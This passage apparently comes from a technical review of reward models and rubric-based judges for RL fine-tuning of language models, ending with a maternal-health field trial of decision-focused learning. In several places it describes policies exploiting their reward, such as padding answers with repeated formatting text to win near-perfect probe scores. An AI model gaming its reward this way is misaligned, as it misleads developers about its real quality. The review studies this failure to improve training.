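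Two further theorems cover a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. In one, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while training with one that misranks almost every pair of answers improves it quickly, because that model gives a single excellent answer a far higher score than everything else. The other theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, a reward model that only distinguishes good proofs from excellent ones would give nearly equal scores to everything written by a policy that cannot yet write a proof, but it could be very useful for training a stronger policy.

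#### Tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy

To test the theory, they used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, three times with each reward model. Five proxies were trained on ArmoRM's labels for different mixtures of *on-policy* answers, which the starting policy wrote, and *off-policy* answers from other models. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's rankings but moved its scores closer together. They first put all the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply the variance by 100.

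| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

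Training on the squeezed model raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised it faster than training on ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, the gold score under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so accuracy became more important.

After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Razin and colleagues note that the negative correlations depend on including the squeezed model, which they built to be accurate but slow, so the correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five ordinary proxies, on-policy accuracy and reward variance rise together almost perfectly, so we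 cannot tell from those models alone which of the two matters. The case for variance as a separate cause rests on the theorem and the squeezed model.

Another experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. Which reward model trained the best policy depended on the starting policy. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise to match. The main tests again used ArmoRM as the gold model, so the results measure agreement with one automatic scorer, not with people.

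#### What normalising within a group changes

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.9990, 0.9992, 0.9994 and 0.9996 have the same effect as scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This removes much of the slowness in the two-answer example, where the only fault was the small gap between the scores.

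If all the answers in a group get the same score, dividing by the standard deviation cannot help, because every difference is still zero and the group provides no training signal. If the scores differ only by tiny random errors, the division enlarges those errors until they count as much as real differences in quality. It also leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it cannot make an inaccurate reward model more accurate. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory carry over to GRPO, but their theorem concerns rewards without this rescaling.

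### Judges that score each criterion

For open-ended questions, developers often replace the reward model with a language model that judges each answer against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how the judge reported its decisions and measured both its accuracy and the performance of the policies trained with it. The policies had 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and were trained with GRPO, using eight answers per question. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B.

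One experiment compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With four equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only five different rewards, while ratings allow 41. Ratings reduced the number of tied answers in all eight settings and trained the better policy in 10 of 16 tests, which could easily happen by chance. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings trained the better policy in seven of eight tests, even though the judge's measured accuracy was lower with ratings in all four settings. This is the study's clearest case of worse judgments and better policies, but the two accuracy figures are not fully comparable, because a rating that misses by one point gets 90% credit and a wrong true-or-false verdict gets none.

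Fewer tied rewards do not fully explain the better policies. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts without a critique, 39% of the medical answer groups for the larger policy had identical rewards and so provided no signal. When it wrote a critique before the verdict, only 6% did. Yet the policies scored almost the same on both medical tests (0.262 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321).

In the other comparisons, more accurate judging often trained the better policy. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best policy in 12 of 16 tests. Judging all the criteria in a single call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and trained the better policy in only six of 16 tests. A developer can therefore use accuracy to reject a poor way of questioning the judge, though it may not identify the best one.

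GPT-OSS-120B graded all the finished policies, and it belongs to the same family as the judge for which ratings helped most. Policies trained on finer scores may have learned more of that family's biases and received higher grades as a result. Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy with 7 billion parameters using a Qwen judge, which is from a different family than the grader. Ratings did better in three of four tests, but these figures are the best results from each run, with no measure of variation between runs.

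### Choosing a judge by the policy it trains

A developer can train a policy with each candidate judge instead of predicting which will work best. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with five judges in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Four were probes that use a frozen language model's activations to estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. The fifth wrote its verdicts as text. They used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, under the same settings.

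For each judge, the table gives its agreement with GPT-4o's labels on stored answers (1 is perfect) and GPT-4o's average score for the finished policy. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement on stored answers | Score of trained policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
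| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The probe that agreed best with the stored labels produced the worst policy, and the judge with by far the lowest agreement produced the second-best. The agreement scores come from separate probes fitted on more training data, so they describe the type of judge more than the exact classifier that supplied the rewards.

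Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored answers too similarly. Near the end of training, they examined eight groups of four answers for three of the judges. The average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005 for the 8B probe, 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the written verdicts. This looks like the low reward variance in Razin's theorem. However, standard GRPO would enlarge even differences of 0.0005, so the larger problem may be that these differences are mostly noise.

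The policy may have learned to exploit the probe by the time the scores were measured, in which case the nearly identical scores would be a result of overoptimisation and not the original cause of the poor training. By then, the 8B probe was giving its policy's answers an average of 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the finished policy 0.506. One of the finished policy's answers consisted partly of repeated formatting text, and GPT-4o scored it zero. Measuring the spread of scores at the start of training would help to separate the two explanations.

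GPT-4o also labeled the probes' training data, so the final scores partly measure how well the policies learned GPT-4o's preferences. Two checks suggest that the best policy did improve. In a blind comparison of 100 cases, a member of the research team preferred its answers in 72 and the untrained policy's in six. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither check compared it with the policies trained using the other judges.

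The ranking of the judges is less certain, because each trained only one policy and the test used 100 questions. Even the intervals for the 1.7B and 8B probes overlap slightly. Confirming that the 1.7B probe is better than the 4B probe would take several training runs with each judge and, if the difference stayed the same size, roughly 300 questions. The run with the 1.7B probe alone took almost nine hours, which is manageable for a policy of this size but would be hard to manage for a much larger one.

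## Experiments that train reward models and rubrics by their effects

Xie and colleagues used trained policies only to choose among finished judges. Developers can also let the policy influence a reward model while the reward model is still learning. The mildest way keeps the usual label loss and changes how much each example counts. Other methods reward a model for writing criteria that separate better answers from worse ones, or score a reward model by the policy it produces.

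### Reweighting old labels

When Ackermann and colleagues refit their reward model to suit the current policy, they reuse the old preference labels and multiply the Bradley-Terry loss of each stored pair by

w = π(a)π(b) / (π₀(a)π₀(b)),

where a and b are the two answers, π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting model. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write a and three times as likely to write b, the pair counts six times as much as before. The reward model's training therefore depends on the policy only through how likely it is to write each stored answer.

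The first test was a toy problem in which the policy picks a point on a plane. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to fit the true reward everywhere. Ordinary training stalled once the policy reached a region that the reward model fitted badly. With reweighted refits, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

Long answers make these weights unusable. Suppose both answers in a pair have 50 tokens, and the current policy is 10% more likely than the starting model to write each token. The pair's weight is then 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If the other 999 pairs in the data set each had a weight of 1, this pair would have 93% of the total weight. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise every weight to the power 0.001, which turns 13,800 into about 1.01.

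Their policies still improved considerably. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the "gold" reward model scored the policy's summary above the reference summary 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% with their method, averaged over three runs. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model and GRPO in place of PPO, the figures were 64.9% and 79.8%, from one run each. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points.

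Weights this close to 1 can hardly be the main cause. The method also changes the KL penalty, which normally keeps the policy near the starting model, so that after each refit the penalty keeps the policy near its own latest version. In a separate single-run comparison, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing the penalty without refitting the reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so the new penalty could account for about two-thirds of the gain. Weakening the ordinary penalty helped less than the full method did.

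Varying the exponent also suggests that the weights matter little. With exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no trend. The rest of the gain may come from refitting itself, because a newly fitted reward model probably makes somewhat different mistakes, and some of the policy's exploits then stop working. The toy problem, which used the full weights, is better evidence that reweighting itself helps.

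Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that refits the reward model on new, automatically labeled answers from the current policy. It averaged 57.1%, below ordinary PPO, and its results varied widely between runs. New answers are presumably of limited use if their labels add no information about quality.

### Rewarding criteria that separate answers

A rubric generator is a model that writes the criteria by which a judge scores the answers to a question. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, train one by checking whether its rubrics help a judge to tell better answers from worse ones. A single model, Qwen3-8B, serves as both policy and rubric generator and spends 50 training steps in each role before switching. The judge is the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which stays frozen. The reward for a rubric is

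A rubric's reward is 0.7 × (the judge's score for the better answer − its score for the worse one) + 0.3 × (1 if the rubric has the required format, otherwise 0).

If a correctly formatted rubric leads the judge to give the two answers 0.9 and 0.4, the reward is 0.65. If both answers get 0.9, it is 0.3, and if the scores are the wrong way round, it is −0.05. This reward reflects more of the system than a reweighted label loss does, because it depends on how the judge applies the rubric and on answers the policy has recently written.

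Of those answers, the one that the current policy writes counts as better and the one that it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier counts as worse, so nobody has to label them. (Li and colleagues also describe two other ways to make pairs and say that they use all three by default, but in their ablations they attribute the headline result to this one alone.) Assuming that later answers are better is reasonable while the policy is improving. But if the policy starts to pad its answers, later answers will be longer, and the rubric generator will earn a higher reward for criteria that favour length, which would reinforce the padding.

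Training made the criteria more concrete. Asked for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the answer applied the perimeter formula correctly. The trained model put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144, which is correct and easy for a small judge to check. Over 100 prompts, the share of criteria that contained a specific value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. Part of this increase comes from the training prompt, which instructs the generator to put the expected answer in a heavily weighted criterion when a question has a short answer. Including the answer helps only if the generator can solve the problem, because the judge will reward policies for a wrong answer if the criterion contains it.

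### The accurate reward model with the worst policy

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several sources of reward and tested the resulting policies on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and open-ended writing. They also measured how accurately each source picks the best answer on RewardBench 2, where most questions offer four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The last column leaves out HumanEval+, a programming test with 164 problems.

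| Source of reward | RewardBench 2 | Policy average | HumanEval+ | Average of other 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-RM-V2, a scalar reward model | 86.4% | 59.7% | 47.9% | 60.7% |
| Rubrics by GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7% | 58.7% | 67.4% |
| Rubrics by untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 67.0% |
| Generator trained first, then frozen | 46.0% | 68.3% | 80.2% | 67.2% |
| EvoLM, trained in alternation | 46.0% | 69.3% | 86.2% | 67.7% |

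The scalar reward model, which gives each answer a single number without written criteria, was by far the most accurate, but the policy trained with it was by far the worst. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with overoptimisation. The result illustrates target mismatch in a reward model, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

The table does not include the policy before training, so it does not show whether Skywork's scores damaged the policy or improved it less. More than half of the Skywork policy's deficit against EvoLM comes from HumanEval+ and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On a second programming test, the two policies were only 2.3 points apart. The Skywork policy may therefore have kept most of its ability to program but learned a habit that spoils certain kinds of answer, such as a layout that the testing software rejects. That would still be a fault in the reward,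 though a narrower one than the average suggests. All the methods used the same learning rate and very weak KL penalty, and a stronger penalty might have suited the scalar model better.

EvoLM's lead over the other rubrics is much less secure. Almost all of its advantage over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes from HumanEval+. On the other 11 tests, the four rubric methods are within 0.7 points of each other. HumanEval+ scores ranged from 71.9% to 88.8% across Li and colleagues' variations of EvoLM, so one run of each method is not enough to rank them.

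The ablations also weaken the claim that better rubrics explain the better policy. In one version, the generator's reward was 0 or 1, with no term for format. By the end of training, only 23% of its rubrics were valid, yet its policy averaged 69.5%, slightly more than the main version. When the judge was replaced with models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench 2 ranged from 22% to 68%, while the policy average stayed between 66.5% and 69.3%. Across the six judges, the two measures correlated at about −0.15. The tests may simply respond little to changes in the rubrics, because Qwen3-8B was already a capable model.

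The most direct evidence that alternation helps is its one-point lead over training the generator first and then freezing it. Even in this comparison, the frozen generator had learned from a different kind of pair, because comparing answers from different times requires a policy that changes.

### Groups with identical scores

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reran EvoLM's schedule of fixed 50-step phases and checked, on 100 prompts with eight answers each, how often all eight got the same score.

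| Training step | Groups with identical scores | Rubrics in valid format |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

Between steps 500 and 1,000, the policy's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. Chen and colleagues conclude that better-looking rubrics do not necessarily give more informative rewards as the policy changes.

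The ties may not have caused the plateau. One of the five benchmarks, GSM8K, was already above 95%, which left little room for improvement. The share of ties also rose as the share of valid rubrics fell, possibly because a judge that cannot read a rubric gives every answer the same score. In Li and colleagues' version, the software discards tied groups and samples more prompts until it has 64 groups without ties. That takes about 114 prompts per step when 44% of groups are tied, compared with 88 when 27% are, so ties mainly add computation.

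Chen and colleagues' own method, RACE, separates two causes of ties. If the answers in a tied or nearly tied group are also very similar in wording and meaning, RACE skips the group. If the answers differ, it assumes that the rubric has failed and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for the next round of rubric training. Training switches from the policy to the rubric generator when too many groups have high and nearly equal scores, and switches back when the generator's reward stops rising. The generator's reward is

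new gap between the two scores / max(old gap, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1.

If the old rubric gave scores of 0.90 and 0.88 and a new one gives 0.90 and 0.86, the reward is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8.

RACE's weak point is that it ranks the two answers with the old rubric, which has just failed to separate them clearly. If the old rubric scored the wrong answer slightly higher, RACE rewards the new rubric for widening that gap. When all eight scores are identical, a fixed tie-breaking rule chooses the "better" answer, so that label carries no information about quality. These arbitrary pairs probably add more noise than bias, because the generator does not see the answers when it writes a rubric.

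RACE's policy averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM. All the baseline scores match those in Li and colleagues' report to the decimal, so this is not an independent replication of their ranking. The eight benchmarks leave out HumanEval+, and without it EvoLM leads GPT-4.1's rubrics by only 0.3 points. In RACE's ablations, going back to fixed phases lowered the average to 71.3%. The share of ties under RACE stayed at about 24% late in training.

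### Rewarding rubrics for improving answers

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, update the policy and the rubric generator at every step instead of in long phases. The two share one frozen language model, and each has its own small set of added weights. At each step, a judge scores every answer against every rubric. The generator's reward is the average of four measures:

- **Discrimination:** the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric produces.
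- **Diversity:** how much the criteria differ from each other in meaning.
- **Alignment:** the rubric's similarity to one prepared in advance for the same question.
- **Constructiveness:** how much the policy's answers improve when it revises them using the rubric, as scored with the prepared rubric.

The first measure doesn't depend on which answer is better, so a meaningless criterion can earn a high reward. Suppose a rubric checks whether an answer has an even number of words, and four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.5, compared with 0.11 for a sensible rubric that scores the same answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The last two measures counter this by adding an outside standard. Constructiveness is also the closest to a true system score because it depends on what the policy does with the rubric, but it measures a single revision rather than a trained policy.

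Ding and colleagues trained on HealthBench, a collection of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. They also tried a version without the prepared rubrics. It drops the alignment measure and scores each revision with the same rubric that prompted it. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. All the trained versions started from the fine-tuned model in the second row.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
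|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed, prepared rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without prepared rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

RaR-Medicine contains other medical questions, MT-Bench tests general conversation, and FollowBench tests whether answers follow explicit constraints. The version without prepared rubrics gained almost as much as the full version on HealthBench Hard but fell below its starting point on the other three tests. Ding and colleagues describe its gains as meaningful, but given the results on the other tests, it seems more likely that the policy specialised in one kind of test.

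The substitute for constructiveness may be partly responsible. A rubric that asks for an answer to end with three bullet points can produce a large "improvement" because the policy can easily add them in the revision, and the reward doesn't depend on whether they make the answer better. The fixed rubrics led to similar losses on the other tests, so self-scoring cannot be the only cause.

Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once. They used the same judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, for training and evaluation, so some of the gain in the first two columns may come from learning what this judge rewards. The trained generator's rubrics also ranked pairs of answers poorly. On a separate test, they picked the better answer 51.9% of the time, compared with 48.9% before training.

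### Scoring a reward model by the trained policy

The most direct approach is bilevel optimisation, in which the outer score depends on the policy that the reward model trains. Researchers tried this in games and simulated robots before applying it to language models. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zheng, Oh and Singh added a learned reward to the environment's reward. After each policy update, they adjusted the learned reward in the direction that would have made the updated policy earn more of the environment's reward. This improved performance in most of their tests but not all. The outer score was trustworthy here because the game's score defined success.

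Human preferences are harder to use as an outer score. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, point out that when people label a policy's behaviour, the reward model has already influenced which behaviour they see. Methods that alternate between collecting labels and refitting the reward model ignore this influence when they compute the gradient. PARL includes it by choosing the reward model's parameters ν to maximise

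average of log P_ν(label) over pairs of behaviours produced by π_ν,

where P_ν is the probability that the reward model gives to a person's choice and π_ν is the policy that maximises its reward. The gradient has two parts. One improves the fit to the labels, as usual. The other accounts for how a change in the reward model changes the policy and so the pairs that people compare. This second part requires the hypergradient described earlier, with its inverse Hessian.

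On simulated robot tasks, PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods. Its theory requires each reward model to have a single best policy, a condition that large neural networks generally don't meet.

PARL's preference score still measures how well the reward model predicts labels, not how good the policy is. This matters because the reward model can now influence which pairs it has to predict. The lowest possible loss is about 0.20 when people agree on the better of two behaviours 95% of the time, and about 0.67 when they agree 60% of the time. A policy that sometimes fails badly produces pairs that are easier to label than those from a policy that always does well, so the outer score could favour the less reliable policy. Krueger and colleagues studied the same incentive for a learner to improve its score by changing its inputs. PARL's general form avoids this incentive if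 the outer score measures the quality of the behaviour directly.

### How two levels become one

Zeng and colleagues' method makes two-level training cheaper by avoiding second derivatives. The KL penalty used in RLHF allows a greater simplification, because the policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known formula:

π(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(R(a)/β) / Z.

Here π_ref is the reference policy, R is the reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

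R(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + a constant.

Every reward model therefore corresponds to one policy, and every policy that gives all answers some probability corresponds to one reward model, apart from the constant. So searching for the reward model whose policy performs best is the same as searching for the best policy. DPO uses this formula to fit a policy directly to preference labels. If the outer score is a grade for each answer, the two-level problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on that grade.

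Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with true values of 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1. If the first answer's reward is higher by g, the best policy chooses it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

Setting the rewards to the true values, 1 and 0, gives p = 0.731. The average true value of the policy's answers is also p.

| Reward gap g | Probability of the better answer | KL cost | True value minus KL cost |
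|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.502 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.653 | 0.340 |

If the outer score is the true value alone, its gradient with respect to g is p(1 − p). This is 0.197 at g = 1 and positive for every gap, so training widens the gap without limit. The reward model learns to exaggerate the gap, which cancels the penalty. A gap of 5 with β = 1 gives the same policy as a gap of 1 with β = 0.2. A developer who had added the penalty to keep the policy's style close to the original, for example, would lose that protection.

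If the outer score subtracts the KL cost, its gradient becomes (1 − g)p(1 − p), which is zero at g = 1, so the best reward gap equals the true one. But fitting the reward model directly to the true values would have given the same result without the two levels.

If a flawed grader replaces the true value and gives the better answer 0.6 and the worse one 0.9, the best reward gap with the KL penalty included is −0.3. The policy then picks the better answer only 42.6% of the time, less often than the reference policy does. Without the KL penalty, that share falls towards zero. In both cases the reward model learns the grader's mistake, and training it through the policy does not correct that mistake.

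The two levels are equivalent to one only if inner training reaches the best policy and the reward model can give any answer any score. Real training runs stop early, so a learned reward can still be useful if it helps the policy learn faster, as in Zheng, Oh and Singh's experiments. It can also help by increasing reward variance. Another use might be training other policies with the same reward model. Li and colleagues froze EvoLM's rubric generator and used it to train Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 65.2% and 46.9%. Training with GPT-4.1's rubrics gave 64.4% and 45.7%, about a point lower in each case.

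### Rescoring with outside judges

In the two-answer example, someone had to know which answer was better. The experiments with language models get this information from old preference labels, from the order in which the policy wrote its answers, or from an earlier rubric. An error in any of these can pass into the reward model. Researchers can test whether training has produced better criteria, or only ones that suit a particular judge, by applying the finished rubrics with judges that were not used in training.

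Li and colleagues did this with three judges. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 with rubrics from Qwen3-8B before and after training.

| Judge | Untrained rubrics | Trained rubrics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2% | 46.0% | +19.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% | 62.4% | +22.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.5% | 43.9% | +3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1% | 28.7% | −1.4 |

The gain carried over fully to a larger model from the same family but barely, if at all, to models from other developers. The rubrics may contain wording that Qwen models interpret in a particular way. Mistral-7B may also be too weak to apply detailed rubrics, although the trained rubrics raised its accuracy on JudgeBench, a second test of judging, from 22.2% to 35.8%. Training the generator with five small judges at once made its rubrics work better with OLMo in one version and worse in two others.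 The resulting policies averaged 66.2% to 67.7%, below the 69.3% reached with a single judge.

Chen and colleagues rescored the rubrics from RACE and EvoLM with GPT-5.4 instead of the judge used in training. RACE led by 2.3 points on RewardBench 2 and 4.3 on JudgeBench, compared with 3.2 and 2.8 with the training judge, so its advantage in rubric quality doesn't depend on that judge. However, Chen and colleagues measured EvoLM's JudgeBench accuracy at 32.2% with the training judge, while Li and colleagues reported 44.4% with the same judge. This 12.2-point difference is several times as large as RACE's lead.

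Comparison with human experts is a stricter test. Li and colleagues took medical and research questions with expert-written rubrics, had GPT-4.1 rank pairs of answers using those rubrics, and checked whether Qwen3-1.7B gave the same ranking with generated rubrics. EvoLM's rubrics agreed with the experts' on 58.4% of the medical pairs and 59.3% of the research pairs. The untrained model's rubrics agreed on 53.0% and 57.2%, and GPT-4.1's on 52.5% and 51.0%. EvoLM's rubrics were the best of the three, but guessing would get 50%, so they are still a weak substitute for the experts'.

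Rubrics that do better on such tests do not necessarily train a better policy. Most of the 12 policy benchmarks check the policy independently, because they have known answers or run its code. But developers mainly want rubrics for open-ended questions, which have no such check. The only open-ended benchmark was AlpacaEval, in which an automatic judge compares answers to general requests. EvoLM's policy scored 42.2% on it, below the policies trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 (45.5%) and from the untrained Qwen3-8B (45.9%).

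## Field trials and deployed systems

The first large field trial of decision-focused learning took place in a maternal health programme in India. The non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many stop listening, and 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to continue, but they have time for only a few hundred calls a week, so a model chooses whom to call.

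### A restless bandit

The planning problem is called a *restless bandit*. A gambler chooses among slot machines that change even when nobody plays them, unlike those in an ordinary bandit problem. Mothers similarly start and stop listening whether or not a health worker calls.

The programme counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. For each mother, the planner uses four probabilities of being engaged next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. Finding the best schedule for thousands of mothers is intractable, so the planner ranks them by the *Whittle index*, the smallest bonus for not calling a mother that would make not calling her as good as calling her.

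Suppose a mother who has stopped listening has a 20% chance of being engaged next week without a call and a 50% chance with one. Once engaged, she has an 80% chance of still being engaged a week later. Being engaged next week adds 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 weeks of listening in the long run, so a call adds an expected 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 weeks. That is her index if later weeks count as much as early ones. A mother with a 5% chance of being engaged next week with or without a call has an index of zero, however likely she is to drop out.

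The two-stage model is a neural network that predicts the four probabilities from facts such as age, income and education, and is trained to maximise the likelihood of stored listening records. The decision-focused model is the same network trained on the quality of the resulting schedule. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) made this possible in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. They wrote the index as the solution to a set of linear equations, which gives it a derivative, and replaced the all-or-nothing choice of whom to call with a smooth one.

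Nobody can observe how mothers would have behaved under a schedule that was never used, so the training score is an estimate from old records. The estimate gives more weight to records of choices that the new schedule would make more often, much as Ackermann and colleagues reweight old preference pairs.

The records covered 19,944 mothers over five weeks, and only 3% of the week-to-week changes followed a call. Maximum likelihood therefore fits the two-stage model mostly to what happens without a call, but the planner needs an estimate of the difference a call makes.

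### The 9,000-mother trial

Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023) describe the trial in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*. They randomly selected 9,000 mothers who had registered between April and June 2022 and had listened to at least one message in the previous 30 days. They split these mothers into three groups of 3,000 with similar backgrounds and initial engagement. One group received only the automated messages, the standard care. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 mothers a week for six weeks. The two-stage model selected the mothers to call in one group, and the decision-focused model selected them in the other. The researchers followed all three groups for another four weeks.

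The main outcome was the number of *engagement drops*. A mother who was engaged at the start adds one drop for each later week when she isn't, and a mother who wasn't engaged at the start subtracts one for each week when she is. The group without calls had 1,765 drops in total.

| Compared with no calls | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drops prevented | 560 | 181 |
| Reduction | 31% | 10% |
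| p-value | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Calls per drop prevented | 3.2 | 9.9 |

The 31% reduction is uncertain. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from about 4% to 60%, and the interval for the two-stage model runs from an 18% increase to a 39% reduction.

Verma and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between the two models on the main outcome. They emphasise that one model had a statistically significant effect and the other did not, but this doesn't establish a significant difference between them. The decision-focused group had 379 fewer drops than the two-stage group. If outcomes varied about equally in all the groups, the p-value for that difference would be roughly 0.13. The trial therefore favours decision-focused learning, but there is still a fair chance that the two models were equally good.

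Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), a review of the whole project in *Decisions and Deployment*, repeats the 31% and 10% reductions relative to standard care. One sentence gives 560 as the decision-focused group's lead over the two-stage group, but the original trial report shows that this number is also relative to the group that received no calls.

The review also describes an earlier trial with 23,003 mothers, in which the two-stage approach did much better. Over seven weeks, it reduced engagement drops by 32% compared with no calls (p = 0.044), while calling mothers in rotation reduced them by only 5%. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) later re-analysed that trial with a less noisy estimator and put the number of drops prevented at 815 instead of 622. The two-stage approach achieved a 32% reduction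 in one trial and 10% in the next, a gap as large as the one between the two methods in the second trial. The populations and the trained models differed, so the earlier result doesn't cancel the later one, but the gap shows how much results can change between trials.

### Worse forecasts and better choices

After the trial, Verma and colleagues estimated each mother's true probabilities from her behaviour and compared them with the models' predictions.

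| | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in probabilities, all mothers | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Mean error, mothers most worth calling | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Share of the model's top choices that were truly among the best | 41% | 22% |

The decision-focused model was worse at predicting behaviour overall but better at finding mothers who would benefit from a call. This is expected when a fixed target differs from what the system needs. The "true" values are rough because they come from about ten weeks of behaviour per mother and very few calls.

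Mothers chosen by the decision-focused model also listened to about 17 seconds more of each message in the two weeks after a call than in the two weeks before it. The increase was 7 seconds for those chosen by the two-stage model, and the difference between the groups was significant. This is weaker evidence than the main outcome, because if a model picks mothers during an unusually bad two weeks, their listening will recover even if the calls do nothing.

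In a simulation with 100 mothers, the advantage of decision-focused training over two-stage training was largest when data were scarcest and shrank as records accumulated. The theory for nearly correct models predicts the opposite for small samples. The simulation result may differ because two-stage training needs many records to learn anything useful about the rare calls.

### A more sensitive comparison

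The original analysis compared everyone in each group, including the 1,200 mothers per group who never got a call. These mothers add noise but no information about the calls. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on the trial, removed them from the comparison in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*. They ran each model on the group without calls to find the mothers it would have chosen, then compared those mothers with the ones it actually chose.

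Over the original ten weeks, the lower end of the 95% interval for the decision-focused model was still around zero, so the evidence that its calls worked on average was borderline. The interval for the two-stage model extended below zero. But the decision-focused model had a significant positive effect on mothers called early, whether in the first week, the first two weeks, and so on up to the first five. The two-stage model's early calls also had a significant effect after adjustment for differences in the mothers' backgrounds.

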